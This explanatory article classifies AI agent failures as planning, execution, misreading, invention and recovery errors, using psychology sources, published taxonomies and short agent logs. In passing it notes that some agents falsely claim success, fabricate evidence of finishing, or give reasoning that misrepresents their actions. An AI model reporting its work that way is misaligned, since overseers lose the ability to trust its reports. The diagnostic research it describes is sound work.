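# Separating planning errors from execution errors in AI agent failures

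## What is the difference between a planning error and an execution error?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a shop's order system. In a planning error, the agent chooses steps that would not reach the goal even if it carried them out correctly. In an execution error, the agent chooses sound steps but then departs from them. Psychologists made this distinction for people long before language models existed. It is useful for both people and agents because one that already had the right plan gains little from being taught the plan again.

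An agent runs in a loop. It receives an instruction, writes some reasoning and issues an action, usually a call to a tool. The tool returns a result, called the observation, which the model reads before choosing the next action. One turn of this loop is a step. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages how much of the history it sees. The trajectory, also called a trace or log, is the full ordered record of instructions, reasoning, calls and results.

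In each pass through the loop, the agent observes the state of the task, plans what to do, acts, and checks that the action had the intended effect. Agents do not neatly separate these steps. An agent may interpret the last result, change its plan and claim success in a single paragraph of reasoning, so identifying which step went wrong takes some care.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

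The vocabulary comes from the study of everyday absent-mindedness. The psychologist Donald Norman (1981) defined a slip in *Categorization of Action Slips* as an action the person did not intend. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents and explained them with a model in which an intention activates many stored routines, or schemas, one for each component of the task. Each routine fires when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough, and routines for several tasks are active at once, so the wrong one can fire. Norman gives the example of driving to the fish store along a route almost identical to his route home. If the routine for turning off is too weakly active at the junction, he drives home instead. In another incident, someone means to put the lid on the sugar bowl but puts it on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size.

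These people had good plans. Norman deliberately left out bad plans. His table of slips explicitly excludes errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems, which the psychologist James Reason calls mistakes.

Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, from his book *The Human Contribution*, sorts errors in three steps. If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve what the person wanted, the error is probably a mistake, meaning that the plan was inadequate. Reason also divides the path from intention to result into forming the plan, storing the intention until it is time to act, executing the plan, and monitoring progress with occasional checks. Mistakes arise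 in planning, lapses in storage, and slips in execution.

In his medical examples, a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who fails to reduce an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease, because they don't know the disease requires it, has made a mistake. The slip and the mistake may both cause an overdose, but learning more pharmacology would help prevent only the mistake.

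The visible error alone is not enough to identify its cause. Reason illustrates this with omissions. A person may leave out a step because the plan never contained it, because they forgot the intention, because the step dropped out during the performance, or because they missed the gap when checking their progress. He also warns against judging the error by the damage. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same sort of slip at the controls of a nuclear reactor can contribute to a disaster.

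Mistakes are also harder to catch than slips. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's memoir, quotes him saying that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and remain a matter of debate even after someone detects them. Norman's account of how people catch slips suggests why. Detecting an error requires a monitor that compares what happened with what the person expected. This comparison reveals a slip, but after a mistake everything may go as expected until the person fails to reach the goal.

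The classification of lapses is less settled than textbook summaries imply. Norman counts forgetting an intention as a kind of slip, as when one of his informants stood staring into a refrigerator, wondering why he was there. Reason assigns lapses to a separate storage stage, but later in the same chapter he groups failures of memory, recognition and attention together as "execution problems". The University of New Mexico course module *The “Science” of Human Error* quotes his 1990 wording, which places slips and lapses in "execution and/or storage". A summary in *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, defining slips as incorrect execution and lapses as failures of memory. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, which compares definitions, the US Institute of Medicine recognised only errors of execution and errors of planning, which leaves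 lapses without a category of their own. The most faithful reading of Reason is probably that forgetting counts as an execution error in a two-category scheme and as a separate type in a three-category one.

Violations differ from errors in that the person knows the rule and deliberately breaks it. In Darby's account, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 convinced Reason that he needed the category. The operators let the reactor's power fall too low by a slip. When they couldn't raise it to the planned level, they deliberately continued their test, against safe operating procedures. Reason's chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour* treats such acts as decisions not to follow the rules, often made to save effort. A violation can follow a clever plan and flawless execution, so it can't be explained as either a planning error or an execution error. The explanation has to include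 the person's goal and the pressures and incentives they faced.

### Two definitions written for AI

In research on language models, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying out those steps. It adds a third ingredient, knowledge, which is information about the kinds of step available and how to combine them. In the paper's example, an agent that books flights might plan to verify each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, then apply any discounts, then choose on cost and travel time. It executes the plan by going through the flights, at each step retrieving a piece of information and combining it with what it already has.

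Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning from execution to argue that other researchers mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning, and they test this argument by giving models the plan in advance. Two concepts and a supply of knowledge are enough for that purpose. They are harder to apply to the log of a failed run, where the agent may have misread a web page or forgotten what it read ten steps earlier.

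Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, wrote their definitions for that reader. OSReward is a collection of 1,019 trajectories of agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Human annotators judged 579 of these runs to be failures and tagged each with one or more kinds of error:

- A reasoning-and-planning error means that the agent perceived its environment correctly but could not form a sound high-level plan. The category includes missing knowledge of the software, stopping too early and going round in loops.
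- An action error means that the plan and the target were right but the command was wrong: inaccurate click coordinates, a wrong keystroke, invalid syntax.
- A perception error means that the agent extracted or interpreted visual information incorrectly, for example by misreading text, missing an error message or seeing a button that was not there.
- A memory error means that the agent failed to retain, recall or update something it had learned earlier in the run.

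A further tag covers failures that the agent did not cause, such as those due to unpredictable system behaviour. Reason's definition of error similarly excludes failures that result from chance, so a pedestrian hit by falling space debris has not made an error in crossing the street.

The action error is recognisably a slip, and the planning error is roughly a mistake, but the human and machine schemes classify some other errors differently. Norman counts repeating a step as a slip, as when a person pours a second kettle of boiling water into a full pot of tea. Sun and colleagues put repetitive loops under planning, though their memory category also covers an agent that repeats work because it has lost track of having done it. The schemes also differ on errors of perception. Reason puts a train driver who sees a red signal as green under slips and lapses, and Norman counts misjudging the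 situation as a slip even when the person does exactly what they meant to do. Sinha and colleagues make retrieval part of every step of execution, so misreading a record would also be an execution error. Only the OSReward guide has a separate category for perception. A study's count of "execution errors" therefore depends a good deal on whose definition its annotators used.

### One wrong refund, five causes

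A constructed example shows how the same outcome can have different causes. A customer has ordered two lamps, one blue and one red, at €40 each. The blue one arrives cracked, and the customer asks for a refund. The shop's agent has two tools: `get_order`, which lists the lines of an order, and `refund`, which takes an order number and a line number. The blue lamp is on line 1. In all five logs below, the agent refunds line 2, the red lamp, and tells the customer that €40 is on its way. The shop then assumes the red lamp was cancelled and never sends it, so the customer notices the problem only when that lamp doesn't arrive.

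In the first log the agent makes a bad plan.

```
1  get_order(7316)  →  line 1: blue lamp, €40, with customer
                       line 2: red lamp, €40, in warehouse
2  "Same price, so either line pays the right sum.
    Line 2 needs no return parcel."
   refund(7316, 2)  →  ok, €40
```

The agent read the record correctly and the call matches its plan, so carrying out the plan more carefully would not refund the blue lamp. The remedy is to change what the agent knows about refunds, either by instructing it to refund the damaged item or by training it on cases where it matters which item is refunded. If the instructions already contained this rule and the agent acknowledged it but went ahead anyway, that would be a violation, and restating the rule would be a weak remedy.

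In the second log the agent misreads the record. A misreading is a false conclusion from a correct observation.

```
1  get_order(7316)  →  line 1: blue lamp, €40, with customer
                       line 2: red lamp, €40, in warehouse
2  "The blue lamp is line 2."
   refund(7316, 2)  →  ok, €40
```

Given what the agent believed, both the plan and the call were fine. The shop could make the record easier to read or require the agent to copy out the relevant line before acting. Teaching the agent the refund policy would not fix the problem.

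The third log contains an execution error in its purest form.

```
1  get_order(7316)  →  line 1: blue lamp, €40, with customer
                       line 2: red lamp, €40, in warehouse
2  "The blue lamp is line 1. Refund line 1."
   refund(7316, 2)  →  ok, €40
```

Like the lid on the coffee cup, this is the right act on the wrong one of two similar objects. A sensible repair is to make `refund` require the product's name as well as the line number, and reject a pair that does not match. The tool told the two lamps apart by a single digit, a weakness that existed before the agent ran. This is a small example of the kind of flaw Reason (1990) had in mind in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, where he argues that people at the controls are rarely the main cause of an accident. He cites an analysis of 387 root causes of events at nuclear plants,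 in which operators had initiated only about 8%.

In the fourth log, the agent invents a lookup. An invention is either a call to a tool that does not exist or a reported fact that nothing in the run supports.

```
1  "The order record shows the blue lamp on line 2."
   refund(7316, 2)  →  ok, €40
```

The sentence about the blue lamp is almost the same as in the misreading, but here the agent never opened the record, so a clearer record would not help. The scaffold could instead block any refund until the run contains a `get_order` result for that order.

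The last log starts well and goes wrong after a fault in the payment service.

```
1  get_order(7316)  →  line 1: blue lamp, €40, with customer
                       line 2: red lamp, €40, in warehouse
2  "The blue lamp is line 1."
   refund(7316, 1)  →  failed: payment service busy, no money sent
3  "Line 1 does not accept refunds. Try the other lamp."
   refund(7316, 2)  →  ok, €40
```

This is a recovery error, in which the agent fails to notice that something has gone wrong, repairs the wrong thing or claims success. The busy service was bad luck, but the agent made its own error at step 3. Most people would hold that step responsible for the failure, which makes it the decisive step of the run. Code in the scaffold could handle a busy reply by waiting and sending the identical call again, without calling the model. One could also classify step 3 as a misreading of the failure message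 or as a bad new plan, and the definitions above do not settle which label is correct.

A shop that only wants to stop wrong refunds could ask the customer to confirm "red lamp, €40" before issuing the refund. That would catch all five wrong refunds without any diagnosis, but the agent would remain as unreliable as before. To correct the agent, the shop needs to know which of the five logs it has.

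That knowledge depends heavily on the quoted sentences. Without them, the bad plan, the misreading and the wrong identifier would all leave the same log, with one correct lookup followed by a refund of line 2. Norman had the same difficulty with people. He tried to record what each person had been thinking at the time, because an action counts as a slip only in relation to an intention. An agent's written reasoning is the nearest substitute for such a record, but it may not describe what actually produced the call.

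## How do published taxonomies sort agent failures?

A taxonomy of agent failures is a fixed list of defined labels, written so that two people who read the same log will label a failure the same way. Five such lists recur in research on failed runs, and none of them simply divides failures into planning errors and execution errors. They sort failures by the stage of the run, the component of the agent, the visible symptom, the cause, or the person who could repair it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, groups the taxonomies similarly, into those based on system structure, execution stages and the causal lifecycle of a failure. As a result of these differences, an error that counts as planning in one list can count as reasoning, system design or action in another.

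### Sorting by stage, component or symptom

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It covers systems in which several agents divide up a task and pass messages to one another. Six experts built it from 150 runs, within a wider study of seven such systems and more than 200 tasks. It has 14 modes of failure in three groups, which correspond roughly to the time before, during and after the main work:

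- System design: disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not knowing when to stop.
- Inter-agent misalignment: resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning.
- Task verification: stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or not at all, and checking it incorrectly.

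The mismatch between reasoning and action is the closest thing in MAST to a slip. It belongs to the inter-agent group, although it can occur in a lone agent. The other modes in that group need at least two agents, so a single-agent system will look better on them simply because it cannot produce them. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, warns that readers should compare failure profiles only with each system's communication pattern in mind. Conversely, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps do not arise when each agent keeps its own private context, because these modes presuppose that the agents share one process.

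*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) uses a simpler division by stage. Its annotators sorted 104 failures in 204 runs into task planning, task execution and response generation. These categories record when a failure happened, so they don't reliably separate planning errors from execution errors. An agent can misread a file while planning or form a bad new plan halfway through the work.

The AgentErrorTaxonomy, from *AgentDebug*, sorts failures by the part of the agent involved. Its five headings are memory, reflection (the agent's assessment of its own progress), planning, action and system-level operations. The project's code repository, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists 200 expert-annotated runs: 100 from ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, 50 from GAIA's general assistant questions and 50 from the simulated online shop WebShop. The planning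 and action headings are close to Reason's mistake and slip. The scheme works best for an agent with separate modules that a developer can inspect and replace individually. If the model interprets the last result, revises its plan and chooses an action in one paragraph, the annotator has to decide which sentence belongs to which component.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort failures by where they become visible in the trajectory. They derived ten modes from failed runs and from earlier classifications, MAST among them:

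- Reasoning: wrong context, insufficient context, context miss (overlooking information that was available) and instruction unfollowing.
- Control flow: failing to stop after the task is done, stopping too early, and looping.
- Action: action mismatch, invocation issue (a call that breaks the tool's specification) and execution failure.

They then wrote each mode as a condition that their diagnostic tool, AgentScope, can check. For an action at step *t*, an action mismatch occurs when the following is true:

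¬aligned(purpose at *t*−1, action at *t*, tool at *t*, arguments at *t*)

The function `aligned` uses a language model to judge, yes or no, whether an action fits the purpose the agent stated one step earlier. A "no" is close to the definition of an execution error, because the judgement depends little on whether the purpose was wise. Bi and colleagues use "execution failure" differently, to mean that a tool returned an error, a timeout or an empty result.

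To obtain labelled examples, the team took successful runs, inserted a fault of a chosen type into each, and kept 303 that a manual check found valid. They report no annotator agreement for these runs, but this matters less because they knew which fault they had inserted. They spread the faults roughly evenly over the ten modes, so readers cannot tell from the collection which kinds of failure are common. The list has no label for an agent that has the right information, violates no instruction and still chooses steps that cannot work, which is an awkward gap for the study of planning.

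### Sorting by cause or by repair

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, set out to label why each run failed. They annotated 170 failed runs in 11 settings. Of these, 39 come from τ-bench, a simulated retail help desk, 42 from Flash, a system that troubleshoots cloud services, and 44 from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. The other 45 come from earlier collections, including MAST. (An earlier release, which Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes, had 115 runs.)

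The method was grounded theory, in which researchers let categories emerge from the material. Three annotators read runs from the first three systems step by step and wrote a short description of every failure. They merged similar descriptions until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure. Then they froze the definitions and applied them to the 45 remaining runs, as a check that the categories also fitted systems that had not shaped them. The result is nine causes:

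1. Instruction or plan adherence failure: the agent skips required steps or adds unplanned ones.
2. Invention of new information: it relies on something that no input or tool result supports, or leaves out relevant information without justification.
3. Invalid invocation: it sends a malformed call, which the tool rejects.
4. Misinterpretation of tool output: it draws a wrong conclusion from a result.
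5. Intent–plan misalignment: it misunderstands the user's goal or constraints and plans accordingly.
6. Under-specified user intent: it lacks information that it needs, and proceeds without it or fails to ask.
7. Intent not supported: no available tool can do what the user wants.
8. Guardrails triggered: a safety policy or an access restriction blocks it.
9. System failure: a tool or service is unreachable.

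The last three causes point a developer to the tools, access rights and infrastructure rather than the model. The list omits one external cause, a defective task, such as a test that marks a correct answer wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* offers a taxonomy that separates agent failures from task defects. It argues that training an agent on a defective task, as if the agent had erred, corrupts what it learns.

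TRAIL, by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, mixes several of these principles. Patronus AI's *Introducing TRAIL*, from the company that built it, counts three groups, nine categories and twenty types of error:

- Reasoning: hallucinations in text, hallucinations about tools, poor information retrieval, misinterpretation of tool output, incorrect identification of the problem, selection of the wrong tool, formatting errors, and failure to comply with instructions.
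- Planning and coordination: failures to retain context, needlessly repeated tool calls ("resource abuse"), deviation from the goal, and poor orchestration of subtasks.
- System execution: wrong tool definitions, badly configured environments, rate limits, authentication errors, service errors, missing resources, exhausted resources, and timeouts.

Deshpande and colleagues included the service errors partly so that someone can report them promptly to the tool's developers, which separates errors by who fixes them. They drew the categories from existing literature and applied them to 148 runs, some on GAIA questions and some on bug fixes from SWE-bench Lite. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging logs labelled the runs. Patronus AI reports that the work took 110 minutes per run. To provoke more errors in the bug-fixing runs, the team limited output length and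 forced the agent to explore. Some of the labelled errors are therefore responses to those constraints.

Other researchers sort failures by repair. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduces MAST to four categories and attaches a repair signal to each. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) separates the type of fault, its symptoms and its root cause, and one practitioner who reviewed the scheme liked that "it highlights where failures occur in the system". Sorting by repair suits a developer with a bug to fix, but the best repair is not always to the component that caused the failure. In the lamp example, the agent made the error when it planned to refund line 1 but typed line 2, yet the sensible repair was to the `refund` tool.

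### The lamp logs under five schemes

The table applies the written definitions to one event from each of the five lamp logs. "Nearest" marks a label that fits only loosely.

| Event | MAST | TRAIL | AgentErrorTaxonomy | AgentRx | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plan: refund the lamp that needs no return parcel | Disobeying the task specification | Incorrect identification of the problem | Planning | Intent–plan misalignment | Instruction unfollowing |
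| Misreading: conclude from a correct record that the blue lamp is line 2 | No close match | Misinterpretation of tool output | Reflection | Misinterpretation of tool output | Wrong context |
| Wrong digit: decide on line 1, refund line 2 | Reasoning–action mismatch | Selection of the wrong tool (nearest) | Action | Instruction or plan adherence failure | Action mismatch |
| Invented lookup: cite a record that the agent never opened | No close match | Hallucination about a tool | Memory | Invention of new information | Wrong context |
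| Bad recovery: take a busy payment service as a reason to refund the other lamp | Drifting off the task (nearest) | Misinterpretation of tool output | Reflection | Misinterpretation of tool output | Wrong context |

The wrong digit is the clearest execution error of the five, because the agent chose the right tool but gave it the wrong value. TRAIL has no exact label for this. In the closest example, the agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen. The annotators called that a tool selection error, which belongs to TRAIL's reasoning group. TRAIL's system execution group contains faults in the surrounding software, such as rate limits and timeouts, which are not execution errors in the psychologists' sense.

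AgentScope labels the misreading, the invented lookup and the bad recovery all as wrong context, although the shop would need a different repair for each. The label applies whenever the agent asserts something that the run does not contain.

MAST has no good label for either the misreading or the invention. An annotator would probably label the outcome instead, recording that the agent disobeyed the task specification, as in the first log. When Barke and colleagues ran their automatic labeller on all 1,022 MAST runs, it assigned 7.6% of them a cause that has no counterpart in MAST.

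The AgentErrorTaxonomy placements are the least certain because the taxonomy has no component for reading. The misreading belongs under "reflection" if interpreting a result counts as reflection, but an annotator who treats the order record as stored information might choose "memory".

The taxonomies also classify loops differently. When an agent keeps repeating an action without progress, MAST classifies this as a system design failure, AgentScope as a control-flow failure, and TRAIL as a planning and coordination failure. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* also places it under planning, as a failure to learn from past errors. A figure for "planning failures" can therefore vary a good deal depending on whether the taxonomy includes loops in that category.

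### Was the plan itself correct?

Two of the AgentRx causes are easy to confuse because in both the agent does something the user did not want. Barke and colleagues call it an adherence failure when the agent departs from a correct plan, and intent–plan misalignment when the plan itself is wrong.

The annotators turned this into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For an adherence failure, the agent must have had the same goal as the user and already had all the information it needed, but skipped, reordered or replaced an action that the policy or the correct solution required. For misalignment, the agent must have pursued a different goal or broken a key constraint because it misunderstood what the user wanted, and a tool error must not be the main cause.

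The test works well on two of the lamp logs. The agent that wrote "Refund line 1" had a correct plan but didn't follow it, so this is an adherence failure. The agent that refunded the red lamp to avoid a return parcel treated its task as paying out €40, but the customer wanted a refund for a particular lamp. Its plan was wrong, so this is misalignment.

Under the adherence heading, the plan can be a fixed procedure, the domain policy or the orders of a coordinating agent, so it is less clear whose plan a failure should be judged against. Suppose the shop's policy states that a refund must go to the damaged item. The agent that wanted to avoid the parcel has now also departed from a required action. Because of the written rule, an annotator could reasonably choose adherence failure, even though the agent behaved the same as before and carried out its own plan perfectly.

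A plan with the right goal but a hopeless method is even harder to classify. When explaining their design, Barke and colleagues describe misalignment as forming the wrong plan from the correct intent, but the checklist requires that the agent misunderstood the intent or the constraints. An agent that understands the goal but chooses a bad way to reach it therefore fits the description but not the checklist, even though this is the central case of a mistake in Reason's sense. In one such case, the coordinating agent in a Magentic-One run repeatedly tried to get information by email. The annotators labelled this misalignment because email "might not be good strategy".

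Adherence failures in AgentRx include slips, deliberate violations and some bad plans that happen to break a written rule. Their total is therefore not a count of execution errors, and the total number of misalignments probably undercounts planning errors.

### One label per run or several

Taxonomies differ in how many labels they give each run, so they produce different statistics from the same logs. Barke and colleagues marked every failure in a run, then gave one label to the critical failure, defined as the first one from which the agent does not recover. Cemri and colleagues allow several labels per run. Deshpande and colleagues label every error they find, for a total of 841 in 148 runs, or 5.68 per run.

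In the lamp logs, all five agents told the customer that the money was on its way without checking which lamp they had refunded. A MAST annotator could add "checking incompletely or not at all" to every run, so a missing check would appear in 100% of failures. With one AgentRx label per run, the same logs yield 40% misinterpretation, 20% each for misalignment, adherence failure and invention, and no missing checks. Both sets of figures would be accurate, but the shop might respond to the first by adding a confirmation step and to the second by repairing the agent.

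When annotators record several labels per run, a failure mode's percentage also depends on whether it is a share of labels or of runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to investigation agents running on three different models. Incorrect verification accounts for 9.1% of its overall profile, apparently as a share of all labels assigned, which on its own would make the problem seem rare, but it appears in between 66% and 94% of failed runs, depending on the model.

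Counting labels also gives long, messy runs more weight. In the AgentRx data, the 44 Magentic-One runs contain 295 marked failures, compared with 55 in the 42 Flash runs and 52 in the 39 τ-bench runs. Magentic-One therefore accounts for 35% of these runs but 73% of the failures. One of its runs has 22 marked failures, many of which are repeated failures to find information for a specified date. Labelling only the critical failure gives that run the same weight as any other.

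When each run gets a single label, its category depends on which step the annotators choose. In another Magentic-One run, the browsing agent failed to download a PDF file as instructed, which the annotators recorded as adherence failures. The coordinating agent then gave the job to a file-handling agent, which saved the file in one place and tried to open it at a path that did not exist. The annotators chose this later error as critical, so the run counts as an invention. If they had chosen the first error, it would count as an adherence failure. Bi and colleagues use a different rule, selecting the failure whose later effects best explain the bad outcome.

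Even a single rule can be ambiguous. Barke and colleagues describe the critical failure both as the first "unrecoverable" failure and as the earliest one from which the agent "does not recover". These wordings can give different results for the last lamp log, where the agent could have recovered from the busy payment service by trying again but did not. The run is a misinterpretation at step 3 under the first wording, but an annotator using the second could call it a system failure at step 2 and attribute no fault to the agent.

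### What high agreement shows

Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

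The published agreement values are high. Cemri and colleagues reached 0.88 for MAST after several rounds of discussing disagreements and revising the definitions, and 0.79 on systems not used to build the taxonomy. The second figure is a better guide to the agreement to expect on a new system. For AgentRx, three annotators independently labelled 30 runs, and pairwise agreement ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, with a reported mean of 0.89. Those runs came from the three systems used to develop the categories, so they do not test agreement on logs from other systems. Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement for TRAIL on a separate set of 63 runs. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a κ above 0.84 on 158 cases for its division between agent failures and task defects.

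Agreement can be noticeably lower when annotators must pick one label from a scheme that allows several. In *Repair or Resample?*, three annotators assigned every category that applied, from only four options, and then chose a primary one. Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two annotators, was 0.62 for the primary category. The annotators agreed better on where to intervene. All three picked exactly the same point in the run in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. People may find it easier to see where a run went wrong than to say what kind of error it was.

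High agreement between annotators shows that the definitions are clear enough for trained people to apply in the same way. Without it, any comparison between two agents might reflect only who read the logs. But annotators can also agree on a label that doesn't identify the cause of a failure. If a guide told them to label every refund of an undamaged item "policy breach", they would agree completely on the five lamp logs, and the label would hide all five causes. Annotators also rely on the same evidence, so if an agent's written reasoning misrepresents what led to its action, everyone who trusts that reasoning will agree on the same wrong explanation.

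Labels from successful runs offer a partial check, since an error that caused failures should at least be rarer in runs that succeeded. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* makes this comparison for incorrect verification, the mode that best separates failed from successful runs in its data:

| Model | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
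| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The label is informative for all three models, most of all for Gemini 3 Flash. But half of the successful GPT-OSS-120B runs also contain an incorrect verification, so the error is not enough to make a run fail. Some failed runs with the label probably failed for another reason.

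## How should misread observations, invented tool calls and bad recovery be labelled?

Misread observations, invented tool calls and bad recovery are hard to classify as planning or execution errors, because an agent can receive a correct observation, form a false belief about it, and then make a plan that would be sensible if the belief were true. Annotators can classify these failures more easily if they take one step at a time and ask what the agent could have known, what it believed, what it decided and what it did.

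In the lamp example, the agent that misread the order record planned and acted sensibly given what it believed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line agents, describes the same pattern in real runs. Once an agent adopts a false assumption, its later reasoning stays consistent with that assumption and moves steadily away from the correct path.

Existing schemes classify misreadings differently. *SING* (2026) counts them as tool-use errors, alongside calls written in a broken data format. *MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) uses "tool response error" both when an agent misreads a correct result and when a tool returns a wrong one, so a count of these errors doesn't show how often the agent was at fault. In *Agent S* (2024), which describes a computer-operating agent, "execution error" includes incorrect decisions, which most other schemes would call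 planning errors.

Inventions are more varied. A call with a missing argument is an execution error if the agent knew the right format. A call to a tool that does not exist comes from a false belief and may belong to a plan that would work if the tool were real. A false report that the work is finished fits neither the planning nor the execution category well. One trace in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, is especially hard to label. GPT 5.4 had background notes stating that a column called `economic_resilience` did not exist in the production database, but it still matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column and ran the query.

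To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it, find its cause and choose a new course. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which tests agents on accounting work, uses the label "self-correction failure" for both failing to identify an error and failing to correct it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish what agents do once a run can no longer be recovered. Some give up, and others repair the wrong problem, repeat the same approach, run checks that cannot change the outcome, or fabricate evidence of success. An agent that repairs the wrong problem has noticed that something is wrong but misdiagnosed it, while one that repeats the same approach may not have noticed anything wrong.

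### Five questions about one step

No published scheme uses the sequence below. It is a synthesis, but each question rests on a published criterion. The annotator chooses the step to explain, usually the decisive step, and asks:

1. Was the information that the agent needed available? Bi and colleagues distinguish insufficient context, where the model's input lacks something essential, from a context miss, where the agent overlooks something in the history. If the information was missing, the annotator notes whether the agent could have fetched it. If the agent asserted the missing fact and relied on it, the label is invention. Barke and colleagues test for this by asking whether the claim is absent from all the evidence up to that step.
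2. Did the agent read the information correctly? Barke and colleagues ask whether its reasoning contradicts the tool's output, omits a crucial part of it or makes a clear logical or arithmetical error. If so, the label is misreading.
3. Was the plan sound, given what the agent believed? The planning label that Sun and colleagues use presupposes correct perception. To extend it to agents with false beliefs, the annotator supposes that the belief was true and asks whether the plan would then have reached the goal. If not, the label is planning error.
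4. Did the action match the plan? Zhang and colleagues speak of "think-act inconsistency" when an agent reasons correctly and then does something contradictory. The label is execution error.
5. Did the agent check the result and respond to what it found? *APEX-Accounting* counts a verification failure when the agent does not verify its final output or verifies only part of it, and has a separate label for failing to retry or use an available fallback. If something had already gone wrong, the label is recovery error.

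The order matters because each question depends on the earlier ones. For example, an annotator must establish what the agent believed before judging whether its plan made sense given those beliefs. The first "no" determines the main label, but the annotator should still answer the remaining questions. Otherwise, a failure in which the agent misread a file and also planned badly would count only as a misreading, and planning errors would look rarer than they are.

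"Recovery error" describes when a mistake happened, so it needs a second label for the kind of mistake. To choose that label, the annotator asks the same questions again about the agent's response to the fault. In the last lamp log, where the payment service was busy, the agent's recovery error was a misreading.

A belief can also be correct when the agent forms it but wrong by the time the agent uses it. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had small Qwen models archive unlocked files while background events switched the locks. After each event, the agent was told which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so it had to work that out from the history. In 75 test cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked before a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if the note was still in its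 prompt, and in 10 if the researchers had removed it. The agent had been told about the change but failed to take it into account, so the answer to the second question is "no". Sun and colleagues would call this a memory error.

The third question can even have a numerical answer when researchers know every possible state of the environment. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put the model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid maze with a key and a locked door. They estimated from the model's internal activations how likely it considered each state, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each one. For an action *a*, the belief–action gap is

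R = max over *a′* of E[g(state after *a′*)] − E[g(state after *a*)]

Here g is the inferred value of a state, and E is the average over the states the agent thinks it might be in. R is zero when the agent takes the best action according to its own beliefs and values. An agent that walks into a wall can therefore have R = 0 if it is confidently wrong about its position, but R will usually be large if it knew the wall was there.

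Average R fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on its beliefs without making them more precise. These estimates are rough, however, since after reasoning the belief estimate identified the agent's exact cell in only 13.1% of states kept out of its training data.

### Two logs from the command line

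In one of the runs that Zhao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. An abridged log looks like this:

```
2      find the .git folder, cd to its parent  →  (no output)
6      create a branch called main             →  (no output)
7–22   write every page of the site in /app
23     git add -A  →  fatal: not a git repository
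```

The `cd` command, which changes the current directory, left the agent where it was but printed no error, although a failed `cd` normally prints one. Probably the search found nothing and the command turned the empty result into `.`, which means the current directory, so `cd` succeeded without moving the agent.

The plan to find the repository and enter it was sound, but the command at step 2 did not carry it out, so the answer to the fourth question is "no". The agent then decided to start building, for which it needed to know its current directory. The log did not show the directory, although `pwd` would have printed it, so the answer to the first question is also "no".

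Zhao and colleagues place the decisive error at step 2, where the agent assumes that it is inside the repository. The unchecked assumption is the better main label, because the agent would have recovered from a failed search if it had checked where it was. The agent also took a blank result at step 2 as success, but that result was compatible with both success and failure, so there was little to misread. The case for a misreading is stronger at step 6, because Git normally prints a message whether or not it creates a branch. Nothing in the log supports a planning error, since every later step made sense for an agent inside the repository.

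In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory, `/srv/shared`, with particular access rules. It began with `sudo`, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights.

```
1  sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared
   →  sudo: not found
2  "It seems I don't have sudo privileges."
   mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research
   →  sudo: not found
3  "I lack permissions to create /srv/shared."
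   switches to /tmp/srv/shared, still using sudo
   →  sudo: not found
```

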